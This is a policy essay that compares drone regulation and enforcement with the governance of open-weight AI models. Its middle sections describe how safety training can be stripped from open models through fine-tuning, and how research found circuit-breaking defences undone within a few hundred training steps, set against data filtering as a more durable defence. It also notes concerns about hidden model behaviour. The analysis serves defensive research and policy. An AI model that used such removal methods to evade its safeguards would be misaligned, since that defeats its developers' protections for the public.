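DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of restricted areas. The app warned pilots near airports and prisons, and the drone would not take off inside a restricted area or enter one. Some people had good reasons to fly there, so in 2015 DJI began letting users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some, but not all, of the areas (Fortune, 2015).

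No law required any of this, but it suited the FAA, which believed that most illegal flights were mistakes. Geofencing stopped people just as they were about to make one, and it also reached buyers who had never heard of a flying club or a safety test.

On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in its no-fly zones in the United States and replaced the block with warnings. Its app now shows the FAA's airspace data, and pilots in the former no-fly zones get an alert but can keep flying. The change also applied to drones people already owned, once they installed the update. DJI (2025) explained that regulators now have their own maps, that Remote ID makes enforcement easier, and that the operator is ultimately responsible for a flight.

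The timing made people suspicious because the Commerce Department had taken a first step towards banning DJI's drones ten days earlier, as Moore pointed out in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*. DJI denied any political motive, and the dates support the company, since it had already made the same change in Britain, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024. But heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* called it unclear whether American hostility had also played a part.

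Five days before the change, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and temporarily put it out of service. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that pilots can bypass the new warnings and questioned whether some can follow the rules. The collision is weaker evidence for geofencing than it looks, because the old system still covered the United States that day and did not stop the flight. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reported that the FAA had temporarily closed airspace in the area, but that a drone needed an internet connection before the flight to receive a new closure. Moore found that the aircraft's path had apparently stayed outside the closed airspace, in which case the geofence was irrelevant.

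The critics still have a point, because a warning helps pilots who don't know the rules, but a block also stops those who know them and are tempted to ignore them. Most careless flyers would not have bothered to defeat the block. Nobody seems to have measured how many flights it prevented, but researchers may still be able to estimate the number because ASSURE's receivers logged drones near airports before and after the change.

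The episode also shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary limit. DJI makes nearly all the drones that ASSURE's receivers detect, so one company's update changed the rules in practice for most American flyers. The FAA had no power to stop the change because it had never required geofencing.

### Builders, and places that ask for protection

DJI's map never applied to people who build drones with open flight software. ArduPilot has a geofence, but the owner draws the boundary, usually to stop the aircraft from straying, and can turn it off. If a government ordered the project to include a compulsory map of airports, anyone could delete the map from the public code and share the result.

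This gap did little harm while builders were a small minority and almost everyone else flew a DJI drone. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, as builders can alter their drones, even if most never do.

The FAA is now trying to protect places instead of relying on limits built into the aircraft. *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) describes a proposed rule that would let owners or operators of certain sites request a drone flight restriction. Eligible sites could include refineries, chemical plants, amusement parks, railway facilities and state prisons. The applicant would have to show that the restriction is needed for aviation safety, to protect people and property on the ground, or for national or homeland security. A standard restriction would cover the applicant's property up to 400 feet, or higher if a structure there is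 taller. The FAA could create a special restriction where it finds a credible threat.

The American Chemistry Council welcomed the proposal. The drone industry's trade association also supported it, but wants companies that inspect infrastructure or spray crops to keep access. Its president said the proposal followed "nearly a decade of delay". The FAA took comments until 5 August 2026.

A site could not jam or capture a drone under the proposal, so the restriction would work only if pilots learned of it and police enforced it. Still, everyone involved could tell whether a flight broke the rule by checking whether the drone was above the refinery. A refinery that fears a cyberattack cannot ask for a similar zone around its computers in which nobody may use a modified AI model, because the attack may come from any country and the traffic rarely shows whether a model helped produce it, or which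 one. The refinery can block suspicious connections, as any company does, but that defence requires nothing of the person who modified the model.

### Refusals that come off

The safeguards in most open-weight models are roughly like DJI's geofence. The model has the dangerous ability, but its developer has trained it not to use that ability. Fine-tuning can weaken that safeguard, sometimes by accident.

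The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that anyone could strip the safeguards from the newest GLM model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Because the model is very large, this costs much more than a hobbyist's ordinary fine-tune, but only one person has to pay for it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expects somebody to strip the safeguards from each powerful new release.

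One of the better methods for making safeguards harder to remove, called circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on dangerous subjects while leaving its activity on harmless subjects mostly unchanged. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on such methods and reports that further training consistently undoes them within a few hundred steps, each of which is one round of adjustments to the weights. In the paper's own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia text. A hobbyist who only wants a model that tells better stories could therefore remove this protection without knowing it was there.

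### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, took a different approach and removed text on risky biology from the training data. A model that refuses is like a drone that will not take off near an airport, whereas a model trained on filtered data is like a drone that left the factory without a part. The owner can still add the part, but has to get hold of it first.

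Researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, software searched every document for a list of terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main data and 9% of a smaller set used in the last phase of training. A gentler version passed the suspicious documents in the smaller set to a second program, trained on experts' examples to tell risky biology from ordinary biology, and removed about 5% of that set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

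O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which a model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

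O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects. The models remained substantially resistant, even after more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on unrelated text restored none of it, so a hobbyist could not undo this protection by accident.

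Three hundred million tokens is ten times what the hobbyist in the earlier compute example used, but only about 1/1,800 of the text these models first learned from. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a person who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The relatively harmless data and questions in their experiment cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would need scarcer expertise. They leave the question of how much dangerous data an attacker would need to future work.

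The experiment also found clear limits:

- A filtered model could use dangerous information that somebody supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the information by searching gains less from the model.
- Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use supplied information, so the two defences worked better together. None of the defences held when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.
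- Filtering seems not to prevent general bad behavior, such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because a model can pick up a tendency almost anywhere, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small share of its training text.
- Teaching the model false biology did not help, and often raised its scores on the test.

The models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test measures only what a model knows, not whether it could guide somebody through laboratory work. A better attack might succeed sooner.

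Even so, filtering is the most promising built-in limit for open-weight models because it reduces the number of people who can make the dangerous modification. By the earlier formula, this makes a dangerous copy much less likely to become public at the same rate of compliance. Filtering also benefits from the permanence that makes open weights hard to govern. DJI could remove its geofence from drones it had already sold, but a developer cannot add the missing knowledge to copies that people have downloaded.

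Filtering would be much less useful against hacking, the area where open models caused the most alarm in 2026. Virology makes up a small part of the internet, and most users would never miss it. Knowledge of software flaws overlaps with ordinary programming, so a filter strict enough to remove it would probably make the model much worse for hobbyists who want help with coding. Filtering has a drawback in biology too, since virology students lose a useful tutor.

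Only the developer of the base model can filter its training data. By August 2025, several leading companies had mentioned doing so, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed or how well the removal worked. A regulator could ask for that information without imposing anything on hobbyists. But most companies that publish the strongest open models are Chinese, and an American regulator cannot inspect their training data.

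### The American ban on new foreign drones

In December 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and important components to its Covered List of equipment it regards as a security risk, and so stopped authorizing new models. Companies generally need this authorization to import or sell devices that transmit by radio. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that the government acted far too late, when police forces, farmers and power companies already relied on DJI.

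In July 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and opened docket 26-189 for comments. DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026) reports that the proposed definition of "military-grade" equipment includes drones with thermal cameras or lidar (which measures distance with lasers), docking stations, crop sprayers and aircraft of 55 pounds or more. The proposal would restrict future imports and marketing, but people could keep flying what they own. DroneXL expects fleets to disappear gradually within two or three years because owners won't be able to repair or replace their equipment. The site is a partner of an advocacy group that DJI sponsors, but any machine that wears out could plausibly disappear this way.

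Most of these categories, such as crop sprayers, matter more to businesses than to hobbyists. The 55-pound line could affect some builders of very large model aircraft, whom Congress had given more freedom in 2024. The Academy of Model Aeronautics asked its members to comment on this proposal and on a second one, about how the FCC authorizes equipment. By the day before the deadline, 2 September, the FCC had received perhaps 2,800 comments on docket 26-189, compared with about 53,000 on the FAA's first Remote ID proposal. Pilot Institute, a drone training company, had read about 2,600 of the FCC comments and found the industry firmly opposed.

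The existing ban affects hobbyists more widely. People who want a ready-made camera drone will have fewer new models to choose from. Home builders depend on a worldwide trade in flight boards, cameras and radio links, much of it from China, and the Covered List includes components too. The ban will probably affect transmitting parts the most, because they most clearly need the FCC's approval. Builders can copy ArduPilot's code for free, but they still have to buy a circuit board to run it on.

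The ban, which is meant to protect national security rather than make flying safer, may also make the FAA's work a little harder. DJI has built Remote ID into its drones more reliably than other companies. If buyers turn to the smaller brands that did worse in SkySafe's test, or to home-built aircraft, fewer drones may send a correct signal.

### The case for and against restricting Chinese models

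In a report, the House Homeland Security Committee compares DJI's drones with Chinese AI models. It points out that someone can remove a camera from a drone or a radio from a mast, whereas a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and built into other products that don't disclose its origin. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American telephone networks. The committee fears that replacing Chinese models would be harder because nobody would know where they all were.

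The committee had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs such models only through American providers, which keep its data separate. According to the same story, a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

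The committee argues that cheap Chinese models create a dependence that Beijing could exploit by raising prices or keeping new models at home. It also warns that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. The dependence argument is weaker for models than for telephone equipment, because a company that has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, though it would lose later improvements. Hidden behavior is a better reason for concern, and it would carry over to any hobbyist's version that kept most of the original weights.

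Uren thinks an outright ban would be a mistake, because the models are cheap, run on users' own hardware, and are good at security work. He cites the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company first asked leading closed models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the request because the providers could not tell a victim's engineers from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. DJI had faced the same problem when its geofence stopped legitimate flights, and it responded by letting verified users unlock some areas. AI companies could do something similar for defenders, which would weaken the argument that defenders need open models.

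Companies have opposed a ban too. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that more than 230 companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and the House committee also recommends building an American alternative. Building one is the proposal most likely to help with hobbyists, because they choose base models on quality and convenience. If a good American model came with dangerous biology already filtered out, many of them would readily fine-tune it. That would not stop people who choose a Chinese model because it lacks such a filter.

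If Congress banned foreign AI models, the ban would work less well than one on foreign drones. Customs officers can stop drones at a port, and those already in the country eventually break. Hobbyists could download a banned model from a foreign website, and the copies they already have do not wear out. The ban would mainly affect American companies and model hubs, which have more to lose than hobbyists do. It would still inconvenience hobbyists, and casual users might settle for the models that remained on the hubs.

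### Why export controls miss published weights

Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they are poorly suited to restricting models that come from China. They could stop American developers from publishing weights, but so far the government has chosen not to use them that way. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. *The Open Weight Paradox* adds that, under the export rules, the department treats technology as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and that published weights need no licence.

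The gap exists for a practical reason. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that nobody can contain the spread of weights once they are published, so a licence would control very little. The gap also creates an odd incentive, because a company may need permission to send secret weights abroad but not to publish them for everybody. By July 2026 the department was not enforcing the requirement even for secret weights.

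The government had meanwhile tried to control access to models that stayed on their maker's servers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to additional safeguards. It argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

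Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. A writer in Lawfare saw this as a direct response. A company cannot train a model in a day, so the order could have influenced only the release's timing and advertising. But the order gave foreign customers a reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off.

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it hosted the model and controlled every copy. No such order could have reached the users of GLM-5.2, whose weights are open.

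Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The natural candidates come before publication, such as the chips that developers train on and the American models whose answers they copy. To limit such copying, Anthropic announced measures in October that it said had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The company also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

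Whether that will slow Chinese developers much is uncertain. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that copying American models could explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 was, and notes that Lambert also thinks people overstate the importance of copying. Both opinions predate Anthropic's new measures. Ball's doubt is more persuasive because OpenAI has a commercial interest in limiting copying.

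None of these chokepoints involves hobbyists. By the time an amateur fine-tunes a model, the chips have already been used to train it and its weights are public. Controls at this level could change which base models are available to amateurs, but they could not govern what amateurs do with them.

### What the government had decided by December 2026

The US position on open models has shifted with their country of origin. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke against restricting them in August 2025. By July 2026 he had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. Uren thought the government would almost certainly soon add Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not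 supply without a licence. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any of them for copying.

Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop Americans from using its models. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3, but people in the United States could still download the model because the list restricts only what American companies sell to Z.AI.

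The Commerce Department did issue a rule in November on remote access to advanced American AI technology, which *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions. Its subject is access to American systems, so it does not address Chinese weights that people have already downloaded. According to the Reuters story of 20 November, US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. The proposals then in circulation were narrower than the drone ban:

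| Proposal | Whom it would affect | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Model hubs and cloud companies | Reportedly under consideration, September |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal agencies, and companies that sell them software built on restricted models | Introduced in the House, 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | Not yet law, mid-October |
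| Public disclosure of Chinese models in use | Companies such as Airbnb | Under discussion, 20 November |
| The House committees' 12 recommendations | Mainly federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Published 20 November |

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among those recommendations an AI bill of materials, which would record the models inside a product. The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

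None of these proposals would forbid hobbyists from downloading and modifying Chinese models. Liability for hosting would affect hobbyists most, because a model hub might respond by removing Qwen and all models derived from it.

Section 1651 is the provision that deals directly with modification. It would cover "derivative models", meaning those that owe their weights, parameters or training outputs substantially to a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This is broader than the EU's one-third rule because it depends on a model's origin, regardless of how much computing the modifier used. A hobbyist's thirty-cent fine-tune of Qwen would count. That makes sense for a military buyer worried about hidden behavior, which a small fine-tune would probably leave in place. It would be a poor way to identify dangerous models in general, because it would cover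 a harmless poetry model built on Qwen but not a hacking tool built on an American model.

Suppliers would also struggle to prove where a model came from, because tracing works poorly for distilled and merged models. The Pentagon can at least refuse to buy anything without good records. Drone buyers can read the maker's name on the box, but buyers of a modified model often have to rely on what its publisher says about its origin.

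Beijing's decisions may end up affecting the supply of Chinese open models more than Washington's. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control, and Uren cites reports that it was considering export limits on new open models. Such limits would stop releases at their source, which an American import ban could not do. Amateurs everywhere would keep the Chinese models they already have but would have to look elsewhere for new ones.

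## Finding and punishing misuse

US authorities catch only a small share of people who fly drones illegally. They usually find them with radio equipment near the flight or by recovering a wreck, and the drone registry mostly helps afterwards. Someone who misuses a modified AI model leaves no wreck or radio signal, but courts can still punish that person for what they did with it.

### Sightings near airports

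The FAA publishes totals of the drone sightings near airports that pilots, police and members of the public report to it. The figures below come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, except the 405 for the first quarter of 2025. I calculated that figure by subtracting the second-quarter count from the total of 1,022 for the first half of the year, which Ryan Wallace, who studies drone safety at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, gave at a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Unmanned and Unchecked* (2025).

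| Quarter | Reported sightings near airports |
|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 382 |
| January–March 2025 | 405 |
| April–June 2025 | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 |

People fly more in warm weather, which explains most of the doubling in Magill's title. Sightings in the first half of 2026 were about 10% lower than a year earlier. They had risen by nearly 13% the year before, although the FAA had been fully enforcing Remote ID since March 2024. Sightings in the final quarter of 2025 were about 20% below those in the same quarter of 2019, even though the number of drones in the country had grown a good deal. That might be a small success for the rules, but pilots may also have become less inclined to report what they see.

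Many sightings may not involve a drone. On 26 June 2026, a United Airlines crew reported one while approaching Newark. The FAA, the FBI and local police investigated and found no evidence of an unauthorized drone. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet while approaching New York's JFK airport, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. Wallace testified that crews had reported taking evasive action in 2.8% of the 2025 cases, or about 29 times in six months. Those reports are probably the most worrying.

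### Fines and prosecutions

In February 2026 the FAA (2026) listed 18 fines for illegal flights made between 2023 and 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023. The agency also suspended or revoked the licences of eight drone pilots in 2025. One of them had flown a drone that became tangled with a paraglider and forced an emergency landing. The FAA can't punish hobbyists this way, because they don't need a licence.

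Drone operators can now be fined up to $75,000 per violation. The maximum was $27,500 when Remote ID enforcement began in March 2024, according to FLYING's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*, and Congress raised it that May. In 2026 the FAA also began to require legal action whenever a drone flight endangers the public, breaks an airspace restriction or furthers another crime. It had previously counseled most offenders.

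Hardee and Torphy (2025), officials of the Justice Department and the FBI, told senators that agents had guarded 73 large events since Congress gave them counter-drone powers in 2018. That was well under one in a thousand of the events that qualified for protection. At the events they guarded, agents detected 1,210 illegal drones and tried to disable 173 of them. They located the operator in 377 cases, fewer than a third, even with trained agents and special equipment on site.

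Agents providing security for the football World Cup had seized more than 300 drones and made eight arrests by July 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). In Atlanta, 95 pilots violated the no-fly zone. Officials told the local station WSB-TV that few meant harm and some had not known about the restriction.

People who misuse drones around prisons are more determined offenders. Federal prisons reported 23 drone incursions in 2018 and 479 in 2024. Some of that growth reflects better detection, because the Bureau of Prisons installed drone detectors at 64 of its 121 sites between 2021 and 2024. But gangs do use drones to deliver drugs, phones and weapons to prisons, and prosecutors have brought large cases against them, including one in Georgia in August 2024 with 23 defendants.

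Drone registration has given prosecutors a charge that is simple to prove. In 2022, staff at a federal prison in Beaumont, Texas, detected a man trying to drop contraband into the prison by drone. The registry had not led anyone to him, but he pleaded guilty to felony registration violations and was sentenced to eight months. A duty to register certain dangerous AI models could help in the same way. If police raided a fraud gang and found an unregistered model, prosecutors could bring a charge without proving which messages it had written. But hobbyists who forgot to register would be guilty of the same offence.

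Sentences for illegal flying alone are usually short. A man who flew over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, hid the drone in his jacket and lied to security staff about what he had photographed was sentenced to nearly four months in prison. A Guam man who posted video of a military site on YouTube got two months' home confinement, according to the Justice Department. The FBI had already warned him about photographing bases. One pilot on Rupprecht Law's list of prosecutions got six months' probation and a $500 fine.

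### The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft

On 9 January 2025, as the Palisades fire burned through part of Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a small DJI drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to see whether a friend's house had survived. Akemann, a computer game developer, flew it more than a mile and a half towards the fire, until he could no longer see it. The drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane, with two crew on board. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the collision left a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing, but the crew landed safely.

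The FBI began by trying to piece the drone back together, according to KABC's *FBI working to piece together drone that damaged super scooper* (2025). Agents also went from house to house asking for security camera footage, according to DroneXL (2025). Catherine Cahill, who runs a drone research centre at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, told the House subcommittee that forensic analysis had been possible because the drone was stuck in the wing. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how the wreck led to Akemann. A prosecutor said in court that he admitted the drone was his only after agents had searched his home. His lawyer replied that Akemann had not known he had hit anything.

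Prosecutors charged him on 31 January, 22 days after the collision, with unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison. He agreed to plead guilty, repay the damage and do 150 hours of community service. His lawyers planned to argue that he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed, according to PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025). They asked for no prison time, and prosecutors asked for 30 days.

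Judge Michael Fitzgerald sentenced him to two weeks in custody, fined him $9,500 and ordered him to pay $147,000. According to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025), the payment covered the repairs and the rent Los Angeles County had paid for the plane during the four days it could not fly. The judge said general deterrence required some time in custody, although prosecutors would not seek any for most misdemeanours.

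Investigators succeeded in this case, but it provides little evidence that the rules meant to identify pilots work. Akemann's drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs 249 grams with its standard battery. If he was flying it for recreation with that battery, he did not have to register it or broadcast Remote ID. The FAA's task force did not consider collisions with aircraft when it set the 250-gram limit.

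### Thousands of reports in New Jersey

In November 2024 people in New Jersey began reporting groups of drones at night, some of them near important infrastructure. The FBI's Newark office opened an investigation on 20 November. On 3 December it set up telephone and online tip lines because calls about drones were overwhelming the emergency number, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024). More than 50 local, state and federal bodies took part.

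The FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 produced leads worth pursuing. In a joint statement on 16 December, the FBI, the FAA and the homeland security and defence departments attributed the sightings to lawful drones flown by companies, hobbyists and police, and to planes, helicopters and stars that people had mistaken for drones. The next month the new administration said the FAA had authorized many of the flights for research and other purposes. Officials took weeks to make a convincing case for these explanations, and many residents did not believe them.

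It is unclear how much Remote ID helped. In principle, a phone app that reads the signal could have settled many of the reports quickly. But stars, airliners and illegal drones all lack a Remote ID signal, so an officer who detected nothing could not tell which one a caller had seen. Police also had no quick way to find a drone's owner at the time. They can now use a lookup service called DiSCVR. According to the FAA, an officer enters a serial number, a registration number or a place and date, and gets back any matching registrations and flight permissions. In a case like New Jersey's, it would mainly help rule out lawful drones.

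AI investigators may similarly receive many mistaken reports as people learn that a picture or message might come from a modified model. No database of lawful models could rule those reports out.

### New powers for local police

Until recently, state and local police could do little about a drone except look for its pilot. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so disabling one could be a federal crime. Intercepting its radio link could break the wiretap laws. In 2018 Congress exempted the justice and homeland security departments from these laws for certain missions. By July 2025 it had extended that exemption twelve times without changing it, while the FBI asked for help from local forces. Robert Dooley, who coordinates drone work for the Florida Highway Patrol, agreed at the House hearing that a typical airport that detected an intruding drone could only watch it.

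Congress widened the exemption in the annual defence bill that became law in December 2025. Trained state and local police and prison staff may now detect drones and, in some circumstances, disable them. The conditions include accreditation, coordination with federal agencies, reports after each operation and audits, according to the Criminal Law Library Blog. Police must generally delete intercepted communications within 180 days and may not use the equipment for general surveillance. The FBI trains officers in Huntsville, Alabama, and a new class graduated in May 2026, according to NTD's *FBI Trainees Graduate From Counter-Drone Academy* (2026). Federal agencies have agreed on a common safety review that could clear previously assessed equipment in 24 hours, according to DRONELIFE.

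These detectors work even when a pilot chooses not to broadcast, because they can pick up the radio link between the drone and its controller. During a flood in Juneau, Alaska, Cahill's team used one to find where an operator was standing, and local police knocked on doors until they found him. Her team has struggled to interest other police, because they are short of staff and have more urgent crimes to deal with. Prison staff were also sceptical until the equipment confirmed a suspected contraband drop, and then they asked for training that afternoon. The country has nearly 18,000 state and local police agencies, so coverage will remain patchy for years.

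Police have no comparable way to act against a modified model on someone's home computer. They could ask a cloud company to cut off a rented machine or a model hub to delete a file, but neither request would affect a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

### Whether any of this deters people

A rough calculation suggests that fines alone deter very few hobbyists. At the survey average of 26 flights each, the 323,000 registered hobbyists would have made about 8.4 million flights in 2025. If 1% of those flights broke a serious rule, there would have been about 84,000 illegal flights and 18 fines, or roughly a one in 4,700 chance of a fine. Even if every fine matched the largest, they would average about $8 per illegal flight. The 1% is a guess, but the true chance is probably lower, because the 18 fines cover flights from three years and include commercial operators.

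Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If so, an FBI team that finds nearly a third of illegal drone operators at a stadium probably deters more people than a maximum penalty of $75,000, at least among those who know the team is there.

Wildfires offer a partial test of drone enforcement. According to *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), the Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, 184 of them at the two big Los Angeles fires, compared with a seven-year national total of 125. More detection equipment means more recorded drones, so the 2025 total exaggerates the growth. Each sighting can pause air operations for up to 15 minutes. After the collision, the FBI and local agencies formed a team that tracked drones from the moment their owners switched them on, and on one day it made 49 detections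 and intercepts. In the first week of the Los Angeles fires, officials found about four dozen drones and police made at least three arrests, according to AIN (2025).

Akemann's prison sentence received wide publicity, but people still fly drones over wildfires, and nobody can say how many incursions there would have been without the sentence. In August 2026 an FBI team detected 41 unauthorized drones near wildfires around Spokane, Washington (*FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response*, 2026). The Interior Department (2026), which counts incursions separately, recorded 53 in 2025 and only four by May 2026, with most of the fire season still to come.

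Dooley said that in the restricted areas his agency monitors, drone detections rose from a few hundred a month to thousands in the eight or nine months after DJI stopped blocking flights. He was speaking from experience, without a controlled count, and better equipment or busier skies may explain part of the rise. Still, an increase that large suggests that DJI's voluntary block had stopped far more flights than the threat of punishment did. If he is right, the block may have been the most effective drone control in the country.

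None of these figures isolates the effect of registration or Remote ID, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to measure it. Researchers could compare how often recreational drones just below and just above the 250-gram limit entered restricted airspace, before and after each rule took effect. The comparison would have problems, because people who choose a 249-gram drone may differ from those who buy a heavier one, and few detectors were running before 2016. For now, the evidence supports saying that registration and Remote ID help investigators in some cases, but their effect on how people fly is unknown.

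### Punishing the act, whoever built the machine

Akemann's prosecutors needed a harm that somebody had noticed, a person they could connect to it, and proof that he had been reckless. They did not need to know who had built his drone, or whether he had altered or registered it. Punishing reckless harm after the fact is the simplest legal technique for governing hobbyists, since it imposes nothing on anyone who flies safely.

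The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, applies the technique to AI. It criminalizes publishing sexual images of real people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a notice, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The Act covers AI-made images if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from real ones. For fake images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children.

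If a teenager posts a fake nude of a classmate, the Act applies to the teenager, whether the picture came from a commercial app, a hobbyist's fine-tuned model or ordinary editing software. California's hidden mark would not identify the teenager, but finding them may not be difficult, because the victim often knows the likely suspects and the platform usually has a record of the account.

Punishing the act also avoids much of the copying problem, because each fake image is a separate offence by a separate person. Deterring each person is likely to reduce the number of victims, even if the model stays public.

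The technique fails when nobody notices or can trace the act, or when the damage is permanent. The 48 hours begin only when somebody reports the image, so a picture in a private group chat may circulate for weeks. Classmates who saved it keep their copies after the platform deletes the post. The criminal offence covers only publishing, so it does not apply to someone who makes such a picture and keeps it. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 but had not become law by August, would also let victims sue people who make or distribute such images. Victims would still need to identify a defendant who could pay.

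Criminal law already punishes fraud and hacking. A House bill, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, would increase the penalties for financial crimes that involve AI. Judging by the drone record, that would do little unless police also catch more of the offenders, many of whom work from other countries under false names. If someone released a pathogen, punishment would come too late to prevent the harm.

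### Banning a tool made for harm

The 2018 law that replaced the old hobby exemption also forbids operating a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without the FAA's permission, with a fine of up to $25,000 per violation. A dangerous weapon is, broadly, anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, apart from a small pocket knife. An officer who sees a gun on a drone does not have to wait for a shooting or prove the owner's intent.

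In the worst cases prosecutors use heavier charges. A Pennsylvania man who used an unregistered drone to drop explosives near his former girlfriend got five years in prison for that and for illegal firearms and explosives. A Tennessee man whose plot against the FBI's Knoxville office involved drones carrying incendiary devices got a life sentence for conspiracy to murder federal employees. The weapons ban is therefore mostly useful against people who have mounted something dangerous on a drone but not yet hurt anyone. The ban has a gap, because a release hook sold for dropping fishing bait can also drop drugs into a prison yard.

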